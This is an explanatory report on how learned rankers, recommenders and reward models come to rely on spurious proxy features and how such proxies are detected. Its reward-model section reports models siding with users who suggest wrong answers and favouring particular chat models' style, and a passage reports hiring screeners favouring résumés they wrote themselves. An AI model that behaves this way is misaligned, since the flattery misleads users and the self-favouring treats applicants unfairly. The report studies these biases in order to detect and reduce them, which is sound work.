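# Finding Spurious Proxy Features in Ranking and Recommender Systems Before Deployment

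## What is a spurious proxy feature, and how does a ranker come to rely on one?

A learned ranker is a model that scores every candidate in a set and sorts the candidates by score. Search engines rank web pages this way, as shops do products, streaming services do songs, and some employers do job applicants. A training procedure fits the scoring rule to records of what people clicked, bought, chose or approved.

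A proxy feature is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for something else, such as a postcode for race or the length of an answer for its quality. Every ranker uses proxies because no database directly records qualities like relevance or talent, and many proxies are harmless. A proxy feature is spurious when its link to the ranker's real goal is accidental, when that link fails under new conditions, or when the ranker is not allowed to use it. A ranker that relies on a spurious proxy can still do very well in testing, so developers need other ways to find the feature before release.

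### How a learned ranker works

A classic ranker receives a list of numbers, called features, for each candidate. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, divide a search engine's features into three groups. Some describe the query, such as its number of words. Some describe the document alone, such as its length or how many pages link to it. The largest group describes the match between the two, such as how often the query's words occur in the text. A function $f$ then maps the feature vector $x_{q,d}$ of query $q$ and document $d$ to a single score $s_{q,d}$, and the system sorts the documents by score. Large systems usually rank in two stages. A fast model picks a few hundred or thousand candidates out of millions, and a slower, more accurate model reorders them. A proxy can affect the ranking at either stage, and a candidate that the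 fast model drops never reaches the slower one.

Training a ranker requires labels. For web search, these may be grades from human assessors; *From Noise to Order* (Ebrahimi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a five-point scale from Bing that runs from Perfect to Bad. Companies also take labels from behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or, for an applicant ranker, which people recruiters hired in earlier years. There are three ways to train on these labels. Pointwise training trains the model to predict each candidate's label separately, even though only the order matters. Pairwise training compares two candidates for the same query and penalises the model when it scores the one with the lower label higher. Listwise training computes the penalty from the whole ordering at once.

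Reward models are rankers of the pairwise kind. A reward model scores candidate responses from a chatbot; developers train it on human preferences and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The usual recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each response $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

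$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

The loss is $\log 2$ when the two scores are equal, falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other's, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model scores the rejected response higher. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. RankNet, a neural search ranker from 2005, has a loss of the same form, with documents in place of responses. *LiPO* (2024) makes the correspondence explicit by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Sun (2024)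 argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order.

So evidence about reward models applies fairly directly to rankers, more so than evidence about image classifiers. One practical difference is that a reward model takes raw text as input, so a proxy such as length has no separate column for a developer to inspect or delete.

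### A ranker with a known fault

It helps to have one ranker whose fault is known exactly. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, built a synthetic talent-search model for this purpose. It adds up an applicant's skills, experience and normalised grade, and then multiplies the total by 0.7 if the applicant comes from one particular university. (Their model has further rules, including a favour for graduates of a different university.) Stripped to the part that matters here, each applicant has a merit score $m$ and a university $u$, and the ranker computes

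$$s = \begin{cases} 0.7\,m & \text{if } u = U,\\ m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A ranker's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when only that feature changes. Suppose four applicants have merit 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the best went to $U$. Attending $U$ lowers that applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.63 and their rank from first to third, so changing only the university moves the score by 0.27 and the rank by two places.

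The rule can change applicants' scores without changing their order. If all four applicants had gone to $U$, every score would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same. If the other three had merit below 0.63, the best applicant would keep first place despite the penalty. The damage the rule does therefore depends on who else is in the pool, a complication that doesn't arise with a classifier because it judges one input at a time.

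Heuss and colleagues described a second ranker with the same inputs, which uses the university only to convert grades from different marking schemes to one scale. That seems reasonable. Finding "university" among the inputs, or even finding that it affects the ranking, is therefore not enough to tell whether anything is wrong.

### Shortcuts, informally and formally

The general problem is now commonly called shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Older names for the problem in machine learning include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

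In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three fit the training pictures, so training on them could not single out the intended rule. People use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

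Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. Split the input into a core part $z_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious part $z_{\text{sp}}$, and let $y$ be the target. The second part is spurious if

$$z_{\text{sp}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{sp}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

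where $\perp$ means statistical independence. To someone who already knows the core features, the spurious feature still carries information about the target during training, and it carries none after launch. A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on that feature anyway. For the applicant ranker, $y$ might be performance in the job, with merit as the core feature and university as the spurious one.

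The condition "given the core features" rules out correlations that the core features already explain. University may correlate with job performance in every year on record simply because some universities admit stronger students. If merit already captures that difference, the correlation is no reason for the ranker to use university as a feature.

### Three cases under one name

The formal definition is precise but covers only part of what people mean by a spurious feature. An employer's data could have produced the 0.7 factor in at least three ways, and they call for different judgements.

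Suppose that $U$ taught an outdated syllabus for some years, so that its graduates did worse in the job than their merit scores suggested, and that it then reformed. An applicant's university was informative about performance in the training data but stops being informative after launch, which fits the formal definition exactly. Whether performance still depends on university among applicants of equal merit is a statistical question, but most of the data needed to answer it arrive after release.

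Now suppose the gap in recorded performance is real and lasting, and that most graduates of $U$ belong to one ethnic group. Because university predicts performance well in training and will continue to do so, it is not spurious by the formal definition. But it is also a proxy for ethnicity, a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that decisions may not be based on. The employer can use statistics to measure how closely university tracks ethnicity and how much accuracy the ranker would lose without the university feature. Whether the employer may use the feature anyway is a legal and moral question that statistics cannot settle.

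Or suppose that $U$'s graduates perform as well as anyone, but past recruiters disliked $U$, and the training label is "was hired". The ranker then learns the recruiters' bias against $U$. If the same recruiters make next year's decisions, the ranker's predictions will match the new data too. The fault is in the label, because being hired is a poor measure of how well someone will perform.

Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, found a clear instance of this in educational recommenders. Developers test these systems by how well they predict a learner's next activity, but teachers and tutoring software choose most of those activities. In a simulation where the learners' needs were known and the platform decided most steps, an oracle with perfect knowledge of those needs scored lower on the standard accuracy measure than models that merely imitated the platform. Deciding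 whether a label is poor takes both a value judgement about what the ranker is for and an empirical judgement about how well the label tracks that purpose. The empirical judgement requires some measurement of the purpose, which the log usually lacks.

Researchers often conflate these cases. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 papers and found four meanings of "spurious": the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it causes social harm. Very few of the papers used the statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. That definition would be a poor guide for a ranker because a non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other,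 but night-time brightness would remain a useful predictor of the tide.

### How rankers acquire proxies

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates spurious correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water) from those that data collection creates (a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures). In any learned model, training tends to favour a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the intended rule, or when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one. A ranker can therefore readily learn to rely on an applicant's university, because the university is a clean entry in a form while merit is a noisy estimate.

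Rankers have a further problem of their own: the data they learn from are largely the product of earlier rankers. People click on what is at the top of the page partly because it is at the top. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analysed the industry's usual remedy, a model with two parts, or "towers". One part estimates relevance and the other estimates the effect of position, and the probability of a click on document $d$ at rank $k$ for query $q$ is

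$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}),$$

with $\theta_k$ for position and $\gamma_{q,d}$ for relevance. After training, developers throw the position part away and rank by $\gamma$ alone.

But the log contains only clicks. If a document has only ever appeared at rank 1, adding any amount to $\theta_1$ and subtracting the same amount from the document's relevance leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. More data of this kind cannot show whether the document gets clicks because it is relevant or because it is ranked first. Hager and colleagues proved that separating the two effects requires either that some documents swap places, so that shared documents link all the ranks, or that documents at different ranks have similar features.

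A new ranker trained on an old ranker's click logs can inherit whatever the old one favoured. If the old ranker put long documents first, those documents got more clicks, so length looks like a sign of relevance. Earlier studies had reported that two-tower models get worse as the ranker that produced the log gets better. Hager and colleagues found that the old ranker adds no bias if the model describes user behaviour correctly, but that it can amplify the model's errors when those errors correlate with document position. Real models of user behaviour are never exactly correct, so this risk remains in practice.

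Position is only part of the problem, because most candidates are never shown. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendations at Spotify, where the log contains only the combinations of user, song and context that the existing system presented. The next ranker has to score a far wider set. In the log, irrelevant properties of a song can correlate with properties of the user because the existing system matched them, and a standard ranker learns this correlation.

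Developers can also create the problem through ordinary good engineering. A recommender's owner has, in principle, every input that led to each past recommendation, so hidden causes should not arise. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, writing from the advertising company Criteo, show how they arise regardless. Their example is a team that retrains its click model every day on the previous day's log. The model uses a user feature $x_1$. The team adds a second feature $x_2$, sees an improvement, and then removes $x_2$ again because it is too much trouble to maintain. The next model trains on $x_1$ alone, with a log from a day when the system was still using $x_2$. What the team wants to know is how often users with a given $x_1$ would click if the system showed all of them item $a$:

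$$P(\text{click} \mid do(a), x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(\text{click} \mid a, x_1, x_2)\, P(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

The quantity the ranker learns from the log has $P(x_2 \mid a, x_1)$ as its last factor, which is the mix of users to whom the old system showed $a$.

Suppose half of the users in an age group are runners, who click on a shoe advert 10% of the time, while the others click 2% of the time. If everyone in the group saw the advert, its click rate would be 6%. But if the old system showed it almost only to runners, the logged click rate will be nearly 10%. The new model will then prefer the shoe advert, which has become a proxy for the deleted feature, to an advert that the whole group would click 7% of the time.

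In the simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate drops the day after $x_2$ is removed and recovers a day later, once the log comes from a system without $x_2$. But if the team runs an A/B test in which only one variant uses $x_2$ and both train on a shared log, the click rate of the variant without $x_2$ stays low for as long as the test lasts, which makes the other variant look better than it is. Separate logs fix this but leave less data for each variant. A similar problem arises when a system is split into modules. If one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales, with different features, each model leaves out something that influenced the data it trains on.

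The simulations are small (two features with five values each, ten possible recommendations, 400,000 samples), and the argument about modules rests on a causal diagram alone. They show that the mechanism works, but not how much harm it does in production. Even so, if the log comes from a ranker that used a suspect feature, deleting that feature can bring its influence back in a form that is harder to see.

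### Why held-out accuracy does not expose a proxy

The standard way to test a ranker is to train it on part of the log and measure its accuracy on the rest. When both parts come from the same source, they contain the same coincidences. In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, the rules based on shape, size and position all pass such a test, so passing it does not show which rule a model has learned.

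If a spurious feature carries information about the target that the core features lack, the most accurate predictor on data from the same source uses that feature. Choosing a ranker by held-out accuracy will therefore tend to favor one that relies on the shortcut.

Felekis and colleagues measured this with a planted proxy. They took real user and video features from KuaiRand, a public recommendation dataset, generated artificial clicks, and added a video feature that had no effect on the clicks but correlated with the users' features. They then compared models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a clicked video above an unclicked one. On held-out data from the same source, a standard recommender reached an AUC of 0.7249 and a version with a training penalty against such associations reached 0.7218, so a developer who went by this test would have picked the standard one. When the researchers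 assigned the planted feature at random and kept the same users, videos and clicks, the standard recommender fell to 0.6914, while the penalized version fell only to 0.7212.

Spotify also compared two such versions of a live playlist ranker on millions of users. They performed similarly offline, but the version with the penalty raised track streams by 0.75% and cut skips by 0.61%. This shows that offline tests can miss a difference that matters to listeners, though it does not identify any particular proxy in the older ranker.

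Tanaka and colleagues saw a much larger gap in a related task, where a model predicts which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on a problem. They stretched the problems' numerical values without changing their order, which makes no difference to algorithms that only compare values. The model's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 both times, so it had looked much weaker than the first model on the ordinary test. Like a ranker, this system scores candidates and picks the highest, but it deals with mathematical problems rather than documents or people, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

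Whole benchmarks can have the same defect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that takes only the last one or two items a user interacted with, follows a graph of which items tend to come next, and sorts the results by similarity. This method matched or beat a broad set of modern recommenders on several popular benchmarks. Jdidou reports similar results on eight educational datasets, where predictors that used only a learner's last activity reached between 81% and 100% of the best accuracy that any method achieved. A model can therefore score well on such data while having learned very little about the user. Running a crude baseline of this sort takes little compute and lets a developer measure how much of the score the shortcut alone could produce.

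### Families of detection method

Finding a proxy therefore takes more than an accuracy figure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts the existing methods into four families. Methods based on model utility look at what a model learns early or easily, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended rule. Perturbation methods change the input and track how the output changes. Explanation methods show a person which parts of the input drove a decision, and that person judges whether they should have. Causal methods model how the data arose, or use data from deliberate interventions. Most of the methods in the survey come from work on images, with a few from audio, and they need some adapting for rankers. A perturbation becomes a counterfactual pair, such as two applications that differ only in the university. An explanation becomes a feature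 attribution, which divides the credit for a position in the list among the applicant's features. Developers can also screen the training data and the outcomes for suspicious associations before they examine the model, or have a language model propose proxies that nobody thought to list. In a blind audit, investigators may use any of these methods or any other tool, but nobody tells them what the fault is, or whether there is one.

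## Which proxies have been found in rankers and recommenders?

Researchers have documented proxies in search engines, reward models and recommenders. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who examined downloadable models after release, and some comes from small models that researchers trained to study proxies. Companies seldom publish what they find in their own rankers before launch, so there are few published cases of a developer catching a proxy in time.

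### Search engines

The best-controlled experiments are on dense retrievers, which often serve as the fast first stage of a search system. A dense retriever converts the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. It usually scores a document by the inner product of its embedding and the query's, and this score doesn't show which property of the text raised it.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, therefore built counterfactual pairs of documents. They started from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked individual facts, such as where Albert Einstein was educated. A template turns each fact into a query, and the annotations identify the sentence that contains the answer. The researchers could then assemble documents sentence by sentence, with 250 queries for each test. In the four main tests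 both documents contained the answer:

- **Length:** the answer sentence alone, against the same sentence followed by other text from the article.
- **Position:** the answer sentence at the start of the document, against the same sentence at the end.
- **Repetition:** the answer sentence plus two sentences that name the subject again, against the answer sentence plus two that don't.
- **Literal matching:** a document that uses the same short form of a name as the query, against one that uses a longer form.

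On average, the retrievers gave higher scores to the short, early, repetitive and literal versions. Fayyaz and colleagues report each preference as a paired t-statistic, the mean score difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, anything beyond about 1.97 in either direction is statistically significant. For literal matching, the statistic was 14.37 for a version of the retriever Contriever and 16.62 for the retriever Dragon+. Dividing these by the square root of 250 gives mean score gaps of about 0.9 and 1.05 times the gap's standard deviation. The preference was therefore fairly consistent across pairs, although a t-statistic doesn't measure how many places a document would move in a real ranking.

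A test that combines several proxies is easier to interpret. One document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it again, but didn't contain the answer. The other had the answer sentence between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers still preferred it every time. The test is deliberately harsh, and nobody knows how often such pairs occur in a real collection, but it shows that someone who knows the proxies can write a page that outranks the correct one.

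Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, ran the four tests on six retrievers and found a significant bias in 21 of the 24 combinations. They then tested the effect of having a language model rewrite the query first, as many systems already do. Rewriting cut the average t-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02, but it had almost no effect on the combined test, where one retriever stayed at 0.0%, a second stayed at 0.8%, and a third went from 2.0% to 3.6%.

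Goyal and colleagues attribute the smaller t-statistic to noise that rewriting added to the scores. More noise means a larger standard error, which lowers the t-statistic even if the retriever relies on the proxy as much as before. The correlation between a document's score and the position of the answer rose, but a developer who tracked only the t-statistic would have thought the problem was half solved.

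The preference for early text seems to come largely from training data. In MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries that many developers use to train retrievers, the relevant text tends to come early in the document. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested this by training eight pretrained models with different architectures. They trained each one four times, on about 41,000 examples with the answer at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly over the three. All eight came to favour whichever position was most common in their training data.

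Spreading answers evenly across positions in the training data reduced position sensitivity, the relative drop in retrieval quality from the best answer position to the worst, by 56–87%. For ModernBERT-base, the drop on a short-passage benchmark was 43% after training on early answers and 9% after balanced training, which also gave slightly better average retrieval quality. This proxy is therefore easy to fix once someone has thought of it. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which rerankers that read the query and document together were robust to position. Using such a reranker as a second stage could undo part of the damage, but only among the documents that reach it.

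### Machine-written text

Newer studies have tested whether retrievers favour text written by language models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same meaning. It measured each kind's share of the top five places, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of them. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results.

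To check that the labels were responsible, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had never seen relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. On that dataset, the human share minus the machine share went from +0.280 to +0.012 for Contriever and from +0.384 to −0.053 for SimCSE. The machine-written passages were often shorter, which could have explained the preference, but the label-trained retrievers still preferred them after the researchers lengthened them.

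Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found a similar result with a different measure. Contriever favoured human-written text on two datasets before it was trained on MS MARCO, and machine-written text on both afterwards. But on one of the datasets, the retriever E5 favoured machine-written text very strongly before this training and less strongly after it.

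It is less clear what the retrievers are responding to. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine-written text has low perplexity, and Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO do too. But the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was only −0.02 to −0.03, which is statistically significant because they had 57.6 million query–document pairs. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. Perplexity therefore looks like a small part of the explanation at most. It is well established that training on MS MARCO can produce this preference, but a developer could confirm that a ranker has it and still not know which feature to remove.

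Based on an experiment with 2,245 human-written résumés, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models used to screen job applicants can favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones by people or other models.

### Reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for five biases and tried to remove those biases with a simple linear correction. Three of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa.

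| Proxy | Test | Result | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct maths answer, concise or padded, against a wrong one | The DeBERTa model rewarded padding; several newer models penalised it | Narrowed the gap |
| Overconfidence | A correct answer that opens with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average | Reduced the penalty |
| Answer order | The correct option in different places | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions | Helped in three models |
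| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer | Models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases | Came with costs elsewhere |
| Model-specific style | Correlation between reward and how typical the text is of one language model | About 0.1 on average, 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Not suited to one |

The length result shows that trying to fix a proxy can reverse it instead of removing it. Developers had known for years that reward models favour long answers, and the newer models were trained on data curated to prevent this. Some of them now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one more often than they should. A test that looked only for a preference for long answers would miss this.

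The correction works on the model's internal representation $h$ of a response, just before the model computes a score. For length, the researchers averaged $h$ over padded answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The model scores $h'$ instead of $h$. The direction for length came from maths answers alone, but the correction also worked on a general benchmark, where it reduced the rank correlation between reward and length in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

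Sycophancy was harder to reduce because a reward model should still reward agreeing with a user who is right. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so siding with a mistaken user was clearly an error. Agreement with mistaken users and agreement with correct ones seem to lie along the same direction, and the researchers couldn't reduce the first without losing some of the second or causing other problems.

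Model-specific style is also hard to remove with a single correction, because style and content are hard to separate. Fein and colleagues measured this style by calculating how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared the result with the reward. For the language models with the strongest correlations, style was associated with 4% to 16% of the variance in response rankings.

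*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reached a related result with a different method. The study used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 chat models. The researchers trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the data, so that each pair of responses was included for 20 copies and left out for five. For each pair, they compared how well the two groups of copies predicted the person's choice. A large gap means that the copies trained on the pair had to memorise it, because learning from other pairs was not enough to predict the choice.

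They then looked for properties of the responses that predicted this gap. One of the two strongest predictors was which chat model had written each response. The reward models were never given that information, so they must have derived it from the text. When a person preferred the response from a generally less popular chat model, copies not trained on the pair did substantially worse.

This proxy has some basis, since the chat models that scored well with the reward models also tended to be the ones people liked. It does harm when a weaker chat model writes the better answer. The finding concerns individual chat models and doesn't establish that reward models recognise which laboratory made a chat model. The reward models were also small, at one and three billion parameters, and the analysis shows associations rather than causes.

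In a second dataset, where one chat model wrote everything, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and they didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The reward models seem to have learned something about how the researchers collected the data.

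### Popularity in recommenders

Recommenders are well known to favor items that are already popular. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a common training method produces this bias. The recommender gives each user $u$ and item $i$ embeddings $e_u$ and $e_i$, and scores the item by the inner product of the two embeddings. Training uses a pairwise loss of the same form as the one for reward models.

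Each time a user chooses an item, training pulls the item's embedding towards that user's. If $U_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$, the expected pull is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta e_i] \;\propto\; \sum_{u \in U_i} e_u \;=\; |U_i|\,\bar{e}_{U_i},$$

where $\bar{e}_{U_i}$ is the average embedding of those users. A hit has a large and varied audience, whose average is close to the average of all users. Hits are therefore all pulled the same way, and the more popular they are, the harder the pull. A niche item has a small audience with unusual tastes, so its pull is weaker and points somewhere else.

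Liu and colleagues measured how strongly item embeddings encode popularity in MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of film ratings. They drew a line from the average embedding of the least popular items to that of the most popular ones and measured how far along it each item lay. This position had a 0.99 correlation with popularity. Some correlation is inevitable because popularity defines the line, but a figure that high means the embeddings encode popularity almost exactly. The effect on a user's list depends on how far that user's embedding points in the same direction.

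Whether this makes popularity a spurious proxy depends on the user, since some people do like hits. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a study with several authors at Amazon Music, separate three things that people call popularity bias: how popular the recommended items are overall, how far the recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how far they depart from a user's own history. An existing measure of the last is popularity lift,

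$$PL(u) = \frac{\text{mean popularity of recommendations} - \text{mean popularity of history}}{\text{mean popularity of history}}.$$

If the songs someone has played average 1,000 listeners and the recommended ones average 1,500, the lift is 0.5. But someone who plays both hits and obscure songs could be recommended only moderately popular ones and still have a lift of zero, so Schirmer and colleagues compare the whole distribution of popularity rather than its average.

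### Gender in podcast recommendations

Embeddings can also encode users' traits. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a production-level model at Spotify that picks candidate podcasts for a later ranking stage. They trained it twice, with and without the user's gender as an input, and tested both versions offline on 19,000 users, half labelled male and half female.

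When the recommender took gender as an input, a simple classifier could predict a user's gender from their embedding 99.3% of the time. Without that input, the classifier was still right about 82–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting gender from the average embedding of three podcasts in a user's listening history was 83.2% accurate with the input and 82.9% accurate without it, so removing the input made almost no difference.

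They then measured how strongly the embeddings associated sports podcasts with male users and true crime with female users. Removing gender from training reduced their main measure of this association by about a fifth, from 612 to 481. Most of it remained because listening habits differ by gender, so a model that learns those habits also learns much of the information about gender.

Beattie and colleagues found that deleting the gender column, the obvious first fix, leaves most of the gender information in place. They didn't test how much the recommendations rely on that information, and a trait can be readable from an embedding without affecting the ranking. They also leave open whether the association is always a fault, since it may help people find podcasts they enjoy while steering them towards what others of their gender listen to.

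### Two older cases

Two earlier cases made these problems widely known. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for scoring job applicants. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's staff had noticed the problem by 2015. They made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company later disbanded the team. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone.

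The other case was found after release. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by predicted cost, as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race as an input and predicted cost well, but the choice of cost as the label made it biased.

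### How the proxies came to light

In most of these cases, someone already suspected the feature. Obermeyer and colleagues set out to compare Black and white patients. Beattie and colleagues chose gender in advance and took the two podcast genres from earlier research on listeners. Fein and colleagues took length, overconfidence and sycophancy from earlier work on reward models, and answer order from work on chat models. Their methods also require choosing a feature first, because building a counterfactual pair means deciding what to vary, and the linear correction needs examples with and without the feature. Repairs often have the same limitation. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in reward models, notes that many existing remedies depend on fixed rules or a predefined list of shortcuts.

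Two studies are partial exceptions. Fayyaz and colleagues compiled their list of biases by reading 60 failed searches with a tool that showed how much each word contributed to the score, although other researchers had already reported the preferences for early text and literal matches. Verhoeven and colleagues supplemented their hand-picked features with an automatic method for extracting patterns from the data. In PRISM, this method mostly found length and compliance with the user's request, which were already among the hand-picked features.

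The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how many proxies a ranker has, because most are ones that people thought to test. Few people would have thought to test for redundant spacing, for instance, but an automated search found that one reward model rewards it.

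## Can screening the data and the outcomes find a proxy?

A developer can run the checks for proxies that take the least effort without looking inside the ranker. Some measure how well the features in the training data predict a protected attribute. Others compare how different groups fare in the finished rankings. Two methods from 2026 use a finished ranking and the candidates' features to infer whether group membership helped produce the order.

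### Features that predict a protected attribute

The simplest check is the correlation between each feature and the attribute. Correlation only picks up straight-line relationships, so a developer may prefer mutual information. For a feature $X$ and an attribute $Z$ it is

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

The result measures, in bits, how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the feature completely reveals which of two equally large groups someone belongs to.

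Checking features one at a time isn't enough. Suppose an employer has records of 400 applicants from a university with two campuses, each of which offers day and evening courses. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B:

| | Day | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| North campus | 100 from A | 100 from B |
| South campus | 100 from B | 100 from A |

Half of the North applicants are from A, and so are half of the day students. Campus and timetable therefore each carry 0 bits of information about the group, but together they carry 1 bit, which is enough to identify everyone's group. Real data are rarely this neat, but weaker versions of this pattern can arise whenever the meaning of one feature depends on another.

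A more thorough check is to train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the features together. A logistic regression that only adds up a contribution from each column would give every applicant in the table a 50% chance of belonging to A, but a classifier that can use combinations of columns would classify them all correctly. So if the prediction fails, the classifier may just have been too simple.

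A screen that flags a possible proxy can also mislead. Given enough features about people, some combination will usually predict sex or race fairly well, as with Spotify's podcast embeddings. A developer who tests hundreds of features will also flag some by chance.

### Association is not use

A bigger limitation is that association screening doesn't involve the ranker, so any two rankers trained on the same data get the same result, whatever they do with the features. For example, three rankers could treat the applicants in the table differently. The first ignores campus and timetable. The second adds 0.1 to the score of everyone from the North campus, which helps A and B equally. The third adds 0.1 for North day students and South evening students, who are exactly the members of A.

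Datta and colleagues proposed a definition that separates these cases in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). They break a program into its component calculations and look for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and causally influences the output. They call this proxy use. Only the third ranker meets the definition, because it calculates something equivalent to membership of A and changes the score accordingly. A test for association alone would flag all three rankers, and a test for influence alone would flag the second and third.

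The definition covers intermediate results, so it includes combinations of inputs that each look harmless alone. A companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the definition to discrimination. Datta and colleagues proved that their detection procedure finds every case of proxy use under their definition and reports nothing else. Somebody still has to judge which cases are inappropriate, and the team's repair algorithm removes only those. Unlike screening, the procedure needs access to the program itself. It would also be much harder to apply to a large neural ranker, whose millions of intermediate values mostly have no obvious meaning.

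### The impact ratio

Outcome measures start from the other end. If a hiring tool selects a share $s_g$ of the applicants from group $g$, and $s_{\max}$ is the share for the most-selected group, the impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}.$$

Under US federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. This is the "four-fifths rule".

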